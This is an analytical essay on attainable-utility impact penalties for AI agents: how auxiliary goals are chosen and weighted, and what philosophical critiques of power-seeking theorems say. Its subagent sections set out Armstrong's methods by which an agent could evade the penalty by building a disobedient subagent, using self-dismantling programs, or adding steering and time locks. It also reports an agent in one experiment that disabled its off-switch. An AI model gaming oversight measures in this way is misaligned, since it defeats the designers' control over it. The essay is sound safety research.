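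Correction is also the only test of whether an agent accepts shutdown. The version of AUP that passed it needed a perfect model of the level to calculate rollouts. The researchers had no such model in SafeLife and used the one-step comparison, but the agent that used this comparison in Correction disabled the switch. The experiments therefore don't show that an agent using the version of AUP that worked in a large environment would let people turn it off.

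In the original blog post, Turner was optimistic that AUP could basically solve the problem of side effects for AI systems less capable than humans. He qualified this in June 2021, saying that damage to objects near an agent tends to affect what the agent can do, but an effect on the other side of the world may not change its attainable utilities at all. Both studies placed the agent in the same small space as everything it could damage, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

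### Later tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested random auxiliary goals in a larger environment than SafeLife, or with agents built on language models. The closest study is by Overman and Bayati, who ran AUP in a 10-by-12 grid where the agent must reach a goal without harming eight species. They chose the auxiliary goals by hand, one for each species, so the experiment doesn't test the correlation hypothesis.

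The experiment does show a weakness of a fixed λ. The number of animals rises in summer and falls in winter, and the AUP agent with λ = 0.2 was too cautious in winter, when it once waited for 33 consecutive steps. Overman and Bayati's method, which adjusts λ after each step according to whether the step was harmful, earned more reward (70 against 62) at about the same rate of harm. They designed the changing seasons to bring out this difference. Their tests with language-model agents did not use attainable utilities.

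Other recent work uses the idea without running such tests. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a similar penalty in proofs about agents that accept shutdown, and one auxiliary reward it suggests is whether the off-switch still works. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that impact measures are still limited to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds. Its main reason is that these measures depend on observing the state of the environment, and advanced agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely.

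## Which goals to include and how to weigh them

Five random goals were enough to detect damage in the small grid levels, but in SafeLife the results changed with the choice of auxiliary function. Designers therefore need a reason to choose one set of goals over another. They also need a rule for combining the goals, because an average can hide an agent's lost ability to attain any single one.

### The same choice with different goals

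In the earlier example, the agent can go only to A from L, but to B, C or D from J. The table gives its POWER at L and J under different assumptions about the final states.

| Assumption about the final states | POWER at L | POWER at J |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A's reward is always 0.9 and the others are uniform | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B, C and D always have the same reward as each other | 0.50 | 0.50 |
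| One state, picked at random, is worth 1 and the others 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One state, picked at random, is worth 0 and the others 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Three states take the place of A, each with its own uniform reward | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ten states take the place of A, each with its own uniform reward | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Fixing A's reward at 0.9 ranks L above J, although the agent at L still has no choice. In Barry's terms the agent is lucky, because every goal in the distribution gives a high reward to the only place it can go. As a measure of control, 0.90 is clearly too high. But designers who were nearly certain that A is good would want the agent to wait at L, so 0.90 could still be the right value to use when deciding what the agent should do.

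The last two rows change only the description of A. For example, A could be a lit room, and the agent could fit any one of three identical bulbs before settling there. If the state records which bulb is in the lamp, and each version of the room has its own random reward, L ties with J. With ten bulbs, L beats J. If all the versions shared one reward, L would stay at 1/2.

Thorstad uses this dependence against the theorems about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state could stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the argument that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown implies that most favour entering Dreamland.

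Suppose the factory robot can enter a cupboard that locks permanently behind it and contains a counter it can set to any of 1,000 numbers. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the robot's POWER is 0.9994 in the factory, 0.9990 in the cupboard and 0.5 if it is switched off. By this measure, the robot appears to lose almost no power when it enters the cupboard, even though it can then do nothing except set the counter.

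Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have two possible replies, and that both have problems. They can say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then the argument depends on what the agent values rather than on counting. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland.

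Designers of an impact measure have a better answer than people who want to predict behaviour, because they choose the description themselves. They can treat the whole cupboard as one state because the counter affects nothing outside it. However, the same rule would probably merge the intact vase with the broken one, since the vase's condition doesn't affect where the robot or the box can go. The vase matters because somebody might want flowers in it, and the designers can't learn that from the robot's movements.

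### When one goal in thirty disappears

Suppose the robot has 30 auxiliary goals, all equally attainable, and one action makes a single goal unattainable without affecting the rest. PENALTY is then one thirtieth of SCALE, so with λ = 0.67 the robot loses about 0.022, compared with a task reward of 1. If γ = 0.996, a six-step detour reduces the task reward by 0.024 through delay alone, so the robot does better by making the goal unattainable than by taking the detour. With 300 goals, it would lose only about 0.002 for the same action, less than it loses from one step's delay.

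Such cases are rare if the agent's abilities rise and fall together, but some things matter for only one purpose. For example, if only one of the 30 auxiliary goals depends on the factory's design drawings, the other 29 do not help protect them.

A worst-case rule would penalise the largest proportional change in any one goal:

worst-case penalty = the maximum over all i of |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| ÷ Qᵢ(s,∅)

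Destroying one goal in 30 now gives a penalty of 1, or 0.67 after multiplying by λ. Each step of ordinary walking still adds a penalty of only about 0.004λ.

The drawback is that any single goal can determine the whole penalty. With one goal for each state, cutting a sheet of metal makes some state permanently unreachable, so it gets the full penalty even if cutting metal is the robot's job. An action that makes all 30 goals unattainable also gets no larger a penalty than an action that makes one unattainable, which brings back the problem of the robot that has no reason to spare the remaining vases. And if the agent has to estimate its attainable utilities, one bad estimate can set the penalty.

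Designers could instead keep the sum and give some goals more weight. If the drawings count 29 times as much as any other goal, the penalty for losing them is half of SCALE. But because the weights must add up to a fixed total, the scaled penalty for losing any other goal falls from 1/30 to 1/58. The designers also have to know in advance that the drawings are important.

A compromise is to square the proportional changes, average them and take the square root. Losing one goal out of 30 then gives 0.18, and losing all of them gives 1. This doesn't require knowing which goal matters, but the protection still weakens as the set grows, and losing one goal out of 1,000 gives only 0.03.

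### Goals as guesses about what the designers want

One principled way to choose the distribution is to base it on the designers' uncertainty about the agent's goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, compare the agent to an Uber driver who has no passenger yet. The driver should wait where he can quickly reach a range of probable customers, rather than where he is equally close to every address in the city.

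They describe a game in which the agent doesn't know the true reward function R, only a distribution D of candidates. At some time t the human reveals R, and the agent pursues it perfectly from then on. The question is what the agent should do until then. Writing R̄ for the average of the candidate reward functions, they prove that its expected score, scaled by 1 − γ, is:

(1−γ) × E[the sum from i = 0 to t of γ^i × R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γ^(t+1) × POWER(sₜ,γ)]

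The first term is the reward the agent can expect before it learns the goal. The second is its ability to pursue whichever goal the human reveals. Here POWER, with distribution D, is part of the answer to a decision problem.

If the human has a fixed chance p of revealing the goal at each step, the agent can simply maximise a modified reward:

R′(s) = (1−p) × R̄(s) + p × (the average of V*(s) over D)

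It does so with a discount factor of (1−p)γ. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 0.6 per step if it breaks the vase while working, or 0.5 if it keeps the vase whole. With γ = 0.9, let the average optimal value be 6 with the vase broken and 8 with it whole. The two values of R′ are equal when p = 1/21, so the robot should spare the vase if it expects to learn the true goal within about 21 steps, and break it otherwise.

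If D contains the designers' real beliefs and those beliefs favour A, the agent should go to L. L's score of 0.90 measures how well things are likely to turn out for the designers, and we shouldn't expect it to measure control as well.

However, the framework doesn't justify AUP's random goals as beliefs. If every state's reward came independently from the same distribution, R̄ would be the same everywhere, and Turner and colleagues show that the agent should then consider only POWER, so it would have no reason to move the box. Designers who give the robot a task and also use uniform random goals rely on two different distributions.

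Nor does the framework support penalising gains. Turner and colleagues rewrite their solution so that it resembles AUP:

reward = R̄(s) − p/(1−p) × (average V* in the baseline state − average V* in s)

The fraction p/(1−p) replaces λ, so an agent that expects correction soon should be more careful. But without the absolute value, the agent earns a bonus for gaining ability. The agent's actions can't change the baseline term, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect which policy is best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing method from their game, and that choosing a baseline and deciding what to count remain "more of an art than a science".

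The difference over gains arises because the game assumes the agent can't prevent correction. The human reveals the whole reward function in one message, at a time that doesn't depend on what the agent has done. AUP penalizes gains to guard against the agent preventing correction. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing our environment might block the correction, or wander so far off that we can't easily reach it.

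They also admit that D is hard to specify. They hope existing methods work reasonably well whatever D is, but leave that for others to prove.

### Goals as later jobs

Krakovna and colleagues draw the goals from the tasks that people might want done next. In its simplest form, their auxiliary reward is:

auxiliary reward = β × the sum over all i of F(i) × V*ᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, V*ᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s, and β is a weight. Each task is to reach one particular state, and F gives every state the same probability of being the target. Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately the special case of their result in which each candidate reward function rewards a single state and the next task has a fixed chance of arriving at each step.

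But the interpretation is different, because a later job doesn't correct the present one. The designers can consistently want the box moved now without knowing what they will want afterwards. This avoids the conflict between the two distributions, but it assumes that the present task's only fault is that it leaves out what comes later.

A reward for keeping tasks possible could also make the agent interfere with other people, for example by stopping the customer from eating the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a baseline to filter out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In deterministic environments, this amounts to replacing V*ᵢ(s) with the smaller of V*ᵢ(s) and the corresponding value in the baseline state. They leave stochastic environments for later work.

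With this filter, the robot gets no extra reward or penalty for faster wheels. If it would have been off in the baseline, every baseline value is 0, so staying on doesn't change its auxiliary reward either. The reward for its current task could still lead it to disable its off-switch.

A uniform F is simple but doesn't reflect how often people request each task. Half of the factory's 760 states have a whole vase, so half of the tasks need one. If only one in 50 requests needed a whole vase, a uniform F would give those tasks 25 times too much weight. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of F open and suggest that an agent could learn it from human feedback.

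### Whether the goals can be neutral

Learning the goals from people would give up one of the method's main advantages. In his dissertation, Turner calls it surprising that random goals make an agent conservative even though they are "uninformative about the correctly specified reward function". If this result holds widely, designers could make an agent careful without first working out what humans value.

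Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested how far this protection extends. They ran an AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary goals in two of the small levels, Options and Damage, and corrected it at step 10 of 20. They then compared its score with that of an agent with no penalty, using goals that neither agent had observed.

| Goal revealed at step 10 | AUP's advantage in Options | AUP's advantage in Damage |
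|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random goals (median) | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 random goals (share on which AUP did better) | 78% | 49% |
| Finish the task without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that goal | −2 | −20 |

(The large numbers reflect the long horizon. With γ = 0.996, losing 2 at every step forever costs 500 in total.)

The last two rows are good evidence for neutrality. Even if the designers had been completely wrong about whether the side effect was good or bad, the AUP agent would have lost little by leaving the matter open. The results for random goals are less encouraging. In Damage, the AUP agent did no better than the other agent on a typical random goal, but did far better on the goal people would choose. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two levels differ. It is hard to conclude from Damage that the agent spared the person to protect its ability to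 pursue random goals in general.

The opposing view is that no set of goals can be safe, useful and neutral about human values all at once. For example, suppose a factory robot can stir sand into cement or wipe the only copy of the factory's drawings, and can't reverse either action. If every arrangement of matter has its own random reward, stirring will tend to get the larger penalty because it rules out far more arrangements than wiping does. If both actions also bring the same task reward, any λ high enough to prevent the wiping also prevents the stirring, which the factory needs to make concrete.

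A defender of random goals can answer that arrangements of matter are the wrong things to reward. Many later jobs need the drawings, and hardly any depend on where a particular grain of sand is. Rewarding goals that resemble possible jobs would therefore increase the penalty for the wiping, without designers having to pick the right job. This seems correct, but it gives up strict neutrality, because designers need to know what kinds of job people care about.

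This difficulty doesn't show up in the small levels because the designers had already solved it when they chose what the states record. The states include things like the positions of the agent and the crate, but not the dust on the floor. A random reward on such states is neutral about whether the crate should be in the corner, but people decided that crates matter and dust doesn't. Neutrality about where the crate should be looks achievable and would still be valuable, even though it doesn't seem possible to be neutral about which differences count.

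### Ranking situations without knowing the goals

A similar limit applies to comparing how much power two situations give an agent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to possible outcomes. He asks whether we could use any complete ranking of situations by power to predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no goals are ruled out and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

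His counterexample uses four outcomes. An agent with a veto can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. An agent with a boost can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the best expected utility in each case.

| The agent's goals | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
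| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All four have independent uniform utilities | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Tarsney calls the agent in the first row easy to please. It mainly wants protection against one bad outcome, so it prefers the veto. The agent in the second row is hard to please and prefers the boost. Neither kind of goal favours any particular outcome in advance, so we can't use our ignorance about the goals to decide which situation to rank higher. His proof actually uses distributions very close to these two, because he doesn't allow any goals to be ruled out. He concludes that a ranking based on first principles alone must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

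Uniform utilities produce an exact tie here, so even a slight change in the distribution can determine which situation ranks higher. POWER can still rank every pair of situations, but only because its user has chosen a distribution.

Some important comparisons of power don't depend on how the goals are weighted. A robot that is switched off can bring about only one future, and if it stays on it can usually produce nearly the same future by doing nothing. Staying on then offers everything that being off offers and more, so it counts as more power under every distribution over goals. Tarsney makes this argument and adds that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, ranks above everything else. He also thinks real choices rarely have this form, because most actions rule out some outcomes while keeping others possible. A designer can therefore trust the measure more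 for detecting a shutdown or a takeover than for comparing two ordinary ways of doing a job.

### From most goals to likely behaviour

The distribution matters even more to anyone who wants to predict what an AI system will do. Thorstad objects that theorems about "most" reward functions assume almost nothing about the people who design these systems. If "most" is meant to describe how a particular agent decides, he replies that the agent maximises its own expected reward and has no reason to care how other arrangements of rewards would turn out. If it means that the designers could easily have produced one of those other arrangements, that needs a separate argument. He gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. The fact that three of the four acts are wrong is no reason to expect a decent person to do one of them.

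Designers' mistakes don't look like random rearrangements of rewards either. The designer who forgot the vase gave the same reward to whole and broken vases, and didn't shuffle the rewards of all 760 states. But we can expect agents to avoid shutdown without relying on shuffling, because the robot must be on to move boxes, reach the dock, arrange flowers or do most other jobs that people would give it. We can check this for the goals that people actually write, which gives better evidence than counting unrealistic ones.

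In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random. Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, has desires drawn independently for each way the world could be, with no way favoured over another. Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if only one of them would bring her resources.

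Sia's random desires do produce some tendencies. She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because the value of an act with many possible results is an average over them, and so it is less often the best of several. In many decisions she is also more likely to keep her present desires and to choose acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency for her to acquire resources or improve her own abilities.

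The result about pairs still allows a strong tendency in the first step of a plan. Suppose an agent must go to L or J and has four plans, which end at A, B, C and D. Any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but three of the four begin by going to J. Similarly, if most good plans began by acquiring resources, Sia would probably acquire them. Gallow's own result about later choices has this form, so the disagreement is partly about whether real plans share a first step in this way.

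Gallow warns that having more choices is not the same as staying alive. In one example, an agent called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Over ten rounds she has 11 possible plans, and 10 of them begin with roulette. If she is equally likely to choose any plan, she will probably play roulette at least once.

This example depends on treating a safe life as a single outcome. Suppose instead that leaving the game keeps all 760 states of the factory open. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the safe option has a POWER of 0.9987. Playing has at most 0.917, because Sia dies one time in six and then has only one future. The ranking changes because of what the description includes after the game, as it did when three bulbs replaced one.

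In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replies to critics that he used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asks which one they would use instead. People who only want to forecast an AI's behaviour can skip that question and study the system's actual goals, but designers of an impact penalty have to put some set of goals into the formula before the agent starts acting.

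## Power that an agent hands to another machine

An agent that can build other machines may gain influence that doesn't show up in its own attainable utilities, however well designers choose the auxiliary goals. Stuart Armstrong worked out how this could happen in a series of posts, most fully in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). He analysed small grid examples by hand, which show what the formula measures but are not evidence of how any existing system behaves.

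### The red button

In Armstrong's main example, an agent gets a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches a blue button at the far end of a grid. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches a red button. The agent starts 8 moves from the red button, so its attainable utility for this goal is γ^8, or 0.430 with γ = 0.9. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot might escape into the real world if it spent too long near the red button.

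A short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one. If the penalty counts only gains and uses the inaction baseline, the agent's attainable utility is always compared with γ^8, because nothing in this grid changes while the agent does nothing. One step from the red button, its attainable utility would be γ, or 0.900, a gain of 0.470. If the penalty weight is high, the agent does better to take a winding corridor that stays at least 8 moves from the red button. That route takes 28 turns, so the task reward is worth only γ^28, or 0.052.

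However, the parts for a second robot are lying next to the agent. Once assembled, this subagent can walk down the short corridor to the blue button in 9 turns. If assembly takes 5 turns, the discounted task reward is γ^14, or 0.229. Building the subagent increases the discounted reward as long as assembly takes fewer than 19 turns.

| Situation | Agent's attainable utility for the red button | Same value calculated for the subagent | Gain that the penalty counts |
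|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at the start, no subagent | 0.430 | – | 0 |
| Agent one step from the red button | 0.900 | – | 0.470 |
| Subagent one step away, ignores the agent | 0.430 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Subagent one step away, obeys the agent | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.470 |

In the third row, a robot is standing next to the red button and the penalty is still 0. The agent would need 8 moves to get there itself, and it can't make the subagent go there instead.

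### Responding to a change of goal

When AUP calculates what the agent could achieve if it switched to the auxiliary goal, it assumes that everything else in the environment, including the subagent's program, follows the same rules as before. Because the agent writes that program, it can decide in advance what the subagent will do if the agent changes its goal.

Suppose the agent can build the subagent in one turn and programs it to take itself apart if the agent then heads for the red button. Pursuing the auxiliary goal after building would take one turn to build and 8 to walk, for a value of γ^9, or 0.387. Waiting one turn before walking would have the same value, so AUP's one-step comparison gives a penalty of 0. The agent never actually heads for the red button, so the subagent never takes itself apart.

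Building a robot usually takes more than one turn, and the agent could incur a penalty before it finishes. An unfinished robot with no program might still become useful for the auxiliary goal, which would raise the agent's attainable utility. Armstrong's agent therefore assembles the body without legs, installs a program that is hard to change, and adds the legs last.

After that, the agent can choose to do nothing (the no-op) forever. AUP compares each action with the no-op, so the penalty for the no-op is always 0, whatever the subagent is doing. In the comments on *In theory*, another post in the series, a reader asked whether the problem was that large changes in the value of waiting go unpenalised. The reply was that AUP penalises only the difference between acting and waiting. If the subagent walled off the red button, the agent's attainable utility would fall to 0 whether the agent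 acted or waited.

One commenter objected that the subagent's program might be circular, because the subagent has to recognise whether the agent is pursuing the auxiliary goal in the best way, but the best way depends on how the subagent will respond. Armstrong answered that the subagent only has to detect movement. If it gets out of the way whenever the agent starts moving, the best way for the agent to reach the red button is always to walk there.

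### Why the agent has to give up control

The trick fails if the subagent takes orders. Suppose the subagent is standing just above the red button and will go south if the agent shouts "go south!" The agent could then get the auxiliary reward in one turn by shouting. The agent's attainable utility is therefore γ, as in the last row of the table, and it gets the same penalty as if it had walked there itself. AUP counts what the agent could do through an obedient subagent as part of the agent's own power.

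Goldman's conditionals lead to the same conclusion. Once the agent has released the disobedient subagent, the subagent will go to the blue button whatever the agent wants, so the agent has no power over it. In Barry's terms, the agent has become very lucky, because it gets what it wants without trying. AUP therefore correctly registers no gain in the agent's power. But this would hardly reassure designers who wanted to limit power, because the agent chose the subagent's behaviour and got the result it wanted.

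Armstrong's earlier post *Appendix*, on how a subagent could become powerful, gives a more worrying example. A long corridor has glowing squares in small alcoves, and any robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on. A robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. An agent with a strong enough penalty zigzags along the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square. This is how the penalty should work, since the agent does its task without becoming more powerful. But if it can build a subagent, the subagent goes straight to a glowing square, teleports to the blue button and completes the task.

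The subagent can also adjust the agent's attainable utility afterwards. If the penalty counts only gains, the subagent can dismantle the agent, with the agent's cooperation. If the penalty also counts losses, the subagent can first commit to teleporting the agent to the red button in two turns if the agent ever asks. The agent never asks, but because it could ask, its attainable utility doesn't fall.

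Armstrong describes an extreme case of this idea, in which an agent sits silently in a box inside its own subagent. The subagent has committed to obeying certain orders, but the agent will never give them. Both have the same task, but the penalty applies only to what the boxed agent could do, so the subagent is in effect the original agent with fewer restrictions.

### Gains, losses and baselines

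How much a subagent can do without triggering a penalty depends on the baseline. With the stepwise inaction baseline and a one-step comparison, the agent can build the subagent without penalty and then do nothing, which leaves the subagent unrestricted. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* extends this result to all impact measures that use this baseline, including those that don't refer to the agent's abilities. One of these is "twenty billion questions", an older proposal of Armstrong's that penalises changes in the expected values of many variables. If the agent does nothing, the actual state and the baseline state are the same, so the variables don't differ and there is no penalty.

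The inaction baseline is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on what the agent has already done. The subagent can still walk past the red button, but if it steps onto the button, the agent could have got the auxiliary reward just by standing still. If the short corridor ran over the red button instead of beside it, the agent's attainable utility would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached, and so would the penalty, so the subagent would have to take the long way round.

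A restriction on being able to do something has become a restriction on doing it. Armstrong makes the difference clearer with an auxiliary goal that rewards a robot only for staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then cross the button without a penalty by pausing there for one extra turn. The agent would be penalised for doing the same, because each step towards the button increases what it could attain.

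Full AUP, the version that left the off-switch alone in the small levels, uses inaction rollouts. When the agent builds the subagent, the designers' model predicts what the subagent will do while the agent stays idle, and the agent does then stay idle. The subagent therefore can't behave differently in the prediction than in reality, and Armstrong concludes that the results for the inaction baseline apply from that moment on. If the rollouts assumed some other behaviour, such as walking in a circle, the subagent could protect the agent's attainable utility only while the agent walked in a circle, and act without that restriction the rest of the time.

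Losses of ability are much harder to hide. In another of Armstrong's grids, the agent is 15 moves from the red button and can make a subagent mobile only by giving it the agent's own legs. The agent's attainable utility would then fall from γ^15, or 0.206, to 0. The subagent could delay this loss by reaching the red button within 15 turns, but the button works only once, so the loss would still occur after the subagent pressed it. The agent can avoid the penalty only by keeping enough control to order the subagent onto the button.

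The difference between gains and losses holds beyond this grid. Two cooperating machines can do at least as much together as the first can do alone, so a penalty that stops the first machine from becoming too weak also stops the pair from becoming too weak. But the pair can become very strong no matter how weak the designers keep the first machine.

AUP penalizes both gains and losses in attainable value, so the agent needs a subagent that obeys it just well enough to keep that value at the baseline. Suppose the agent can reach the red button only through the subagent, and the baseline value is γ^8. The subagent must be ready to go to the button when ordered, and must take exactly 8 turns to get there. Armstrong compares this to someone who carries very little cash but keeps a bank card. The amount in their pocket stays low, although they could raise it whenever they wanted.

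| What the penalty counts | Stepwise baseline, one-step comparison | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Subagent evades it | Subagent mostly evades it |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | Subagent evades it | Penalty still works |
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Subagent evades it | Penalty still works |

Armstrong thinks these results undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. A comment on *Subagents and impact measures*, his short summary of the results, says that the two measures formally have the same problem. They differ in practice because AUP is meant to keep the agent's power low, while relative reachability is meant to keep it high.

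This result is unfortunate for AUP because the part of the penalty that best withstands subagents did nothing to protect the off-switch.

### Restrictions without a second machine

Armstrong's general point applies even without a subagent. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do in the future, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change its measured power.

If the agent in the red-button grid could lock its steering so that it can only walk straight ahead, it could go down the short corridor, right past the red button, without ever being able to turn towards it. A penalty on gains alone would stay at 0 throughout. A penalty on losses would apply to the locked steering, but the agent could avoid both penalties with a time lock. If the agent is one step from the red button and the lock takes 7 turns to open, the agent needs 8 turns to reach the button, just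 as it did at the start.

Designers want some restrictions of this kind. A robot that permanently disables its own cutting tool is less dangerous to the people around it. The steering lock is different because the agent chose it to remove only the options that the penalty measures, without affecting its own plan. AUP can't distinguish these two cases because it doesn't measure how well the agent's actual plan is going.

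### How far the counterexample reaches

The subagent has to keep one number steady for each auxiliary goal, so 30 goals mean 30 numbers. Armstrong accepts that a large set imposes many constraints, but he gives several reasons to expect that a capable agent could still satisfy them. He found solutions for his own grids by hand, an agent in a richer world would have many more actions to choose from, and the subagent would itself be intelligent.

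A large set of goals also constrains the subagent less than its size suggests. The program that makes the subagent take itself apart works for any number of goals, as long as the subagent can tell when the agent has started to pursue one. Under the inaction baseline, the subagent must also not do too well on any of the goals, but this is a weak condition if the goals are random. In the factory with 760 states and uniform rewards, a far-sighted agent could average about 0.9987 per step on any goal it pursued, while a subagent busy with something else would average about 0.5, so the subagent could do a great deal before it exceeded what the agent could have attained.

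Useful work also brings some penalty, so the agent has a reason to build a subagent whenever building it brings a smaller penalty than doing the job itself, even if the penalty for building it isn't 0.

A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* suggested auxiliary goals that a subagent would inevitably affect. One such goal rewards the agent for reaching any state other than the one before it built the subagent. Armstrong replied in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which he thinks may be impossible. The commenter answered that designers only need to identify the starting state.

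The commenter seems right about this, but the proposed goal has another weakness. Taking a single step or picking up a box also changes the state, so the goal doesn't single out building a subagent. Armstrong's other reply is therefore more important, that the penalty for building a subagent must be larger than the penalty for doing the job in an acceptable way. A subagent can control the agent's attainable utilities very precisely, so building one might bring a smaller penalty than almost anything else the agent could usefully do.

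Another reply concerns goals that reward what the agent observes, such as patterns of pixels on its camera, instead of facts about the world. A commenter on *Appendix* claimed that a large set of such goals would not turn AUP into a list of things that mustn't happen, like twenty billion questions, but didn't work out an example. These goals might make some tricks harder, since the subagent would have to manage everything the agent could choose to look at. But they could make others easier, because a subagent that stayed out of view would not immediately change what the camera records.

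The same commenter noted that Armstrong had enlarged the set of actions by letting his agent send requests to the subagent and give it programs that react to the whole history of events. The commenter considered this legitimate but wanted him to state it openly. Armstrong agreed, adding that the larger set followed from letting the agent manipulate anything in the eight squares around it.

The counterexample doesn't apply to the factory robot, which can only move and wait, or to the agents in the small levels of *Conservative Agency*, because none of them can build anything. But Turner defended the penalty on gains mainly with far more capable systems in mind, and these could presumably write programs and assemble machines.

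### Counting the subagent as well

One fix is to calculate attainable utility for the subagent too. In the red-button grid, this gives a value of γ instead of γ^8, which restores the penalty. But the formula would then need rules for deciding which objects are subagents and what each could do.

Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a boulder. Suppose that the agent, instead of building a robot, rolls a boulder down the corridor to press the blue button. As the boulder passes the red button, we would have to calculate what would happen if it "decided" to go south, which makes no sense because its momentum carries it straight on. But the robot can't go south either, because its program sends it straight on. Armstrong asks what distinguishes the two, since both will follow a path that the agent fixed in advance.

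One possible difference is that somebody could reprogram the robot but not the boulder. However, the agent can make the program very hard to change, and a strong enough person could push the boulder. The robot also reacts to what happens around it, but so do thermostats and mousetraps, so we would still have to decide how much reacting is enough. Designers can settle such questions for a single factory by listing the kinds of machine that count, but such lists are brittle, which is the problem auxiliary goals were supposed to avoid.

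Counting everything that could affect the red button would avoid the need for a definition, but "everything" includes people. A commenter on Armstrong's main post considered a related change, which was to drop the comparison with the no-op from AUP's formula. The agent would then have an incentive to stop any human nearby from becoming too good at achieving the auxiliary goal. The commenter's diagnosis was that the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. (Measuring what people themselves can still attain would avoid the question of which machines to count.)

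The same commenter suggested that designers may need some notion of responsibility. If Alice and Bob's son, Carl, breaks a vase, whether he or his parents are responsible depends on many things, including his age, and people have developed complicated rules for such cases. The commenter therefore expected that a robust impact measure for complex environments would have to include specific facts about those environments.

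Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures already had evidence of scaling to complex environments and calling responsibility "a red herring in impact measurement". He thought the conceptual solution was quite simple, because an agent with no incentive to gain power would have no reason to build a machine that gains power for it. The evidence about scaling doesn't settle the matter, since neither the small levels nor SafeLife tested whether an agent would build a second machine to get around the penalty. Turner still took the counterexample seriously. In a comment on *Appendix*, he wrote that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual powers, and he called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He later tried to fix this by replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal.

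One advantage of responsibility over counting the subagent's abilities is that we don't have to decide whether the boulder is an agent. Whoever sets a boulder rolling is responsible for what it hits, and the same goes for a robot with a fixed program. But this works best for damage that has already happened. In the corridor with the glowing squares, the subagent can teleport anywhere before it has harmed anyone, and designers who want to limit power need the penalty to apply then.

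## Whether the agent's own goal could replace the auxiliary set

A subagent can evade the penalty by keeping the agent's attainable utility steady for just the auxiliary goals, which don't include the agent's own goal. In a 2020 blog post, Turner tried to close this gap by making the agent's own goal the only auxiliary goal. The agent would do its task but lose reward whenever it became better able to do it.

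### From survival to the primary reward

Turner first used survival as the only auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 at every step the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. He thought this was a good proxy for power because an agent that gathers resources, avoids deactivation or takes over the world becomes better able to stay on. He also thought that if designers compared acting with waiting over a longer period, such as a week, the penalty would catch all the classic catastrophe scenarios without any information about human values.

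But an agent that searches hard for good plans with a low penalty may find one that greatly improves its prospects without changing its measured ability to survive. For example, it could build a machine that, like Armstrong's subagent, would restrain the agent if it ever started to pursue the auxiliary goal.

Turner reasoned that agents usually gain power in order to achieve their own goals. He therefore put the primary reward R in the auxiliary place, so that V* and Q* now measure how well the agent could do at its actual task:

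penalty = λ × |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)| ÷ Q*(s,∅)

If catastrophes come from power-seeking, as his catastrophic convergence conjecture holds, this should remove the reason to cause them. One possible objection is that the agent maximises the penalised reward R_AUP, not R, so its ability to earn R_AUP might increase unnoticed. Turner answered with an inequality that holds in every state s:

V*_R(s) ≥ V*_AUP(s)

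The left side is the most R the agent could attain, and the right side is the most R_AUP. The inequality holds because R_AUP is R minus a penalty that is never negative, so any policy earns at least as much R as R_AUP. Limiting how much R the agent could attain therefore also limits how much R_AUP it could attain.

However, the inequality only sets an upper limit. Turner notes that attainable penalised reward can still rise until it reaches attainable primary reward, so if the two values are 2 and 10, the first can grow fivefold. For an agent that could already find a way to take over, the limit would be so high that the inequality would hardly restrict it.

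### Changing the formula

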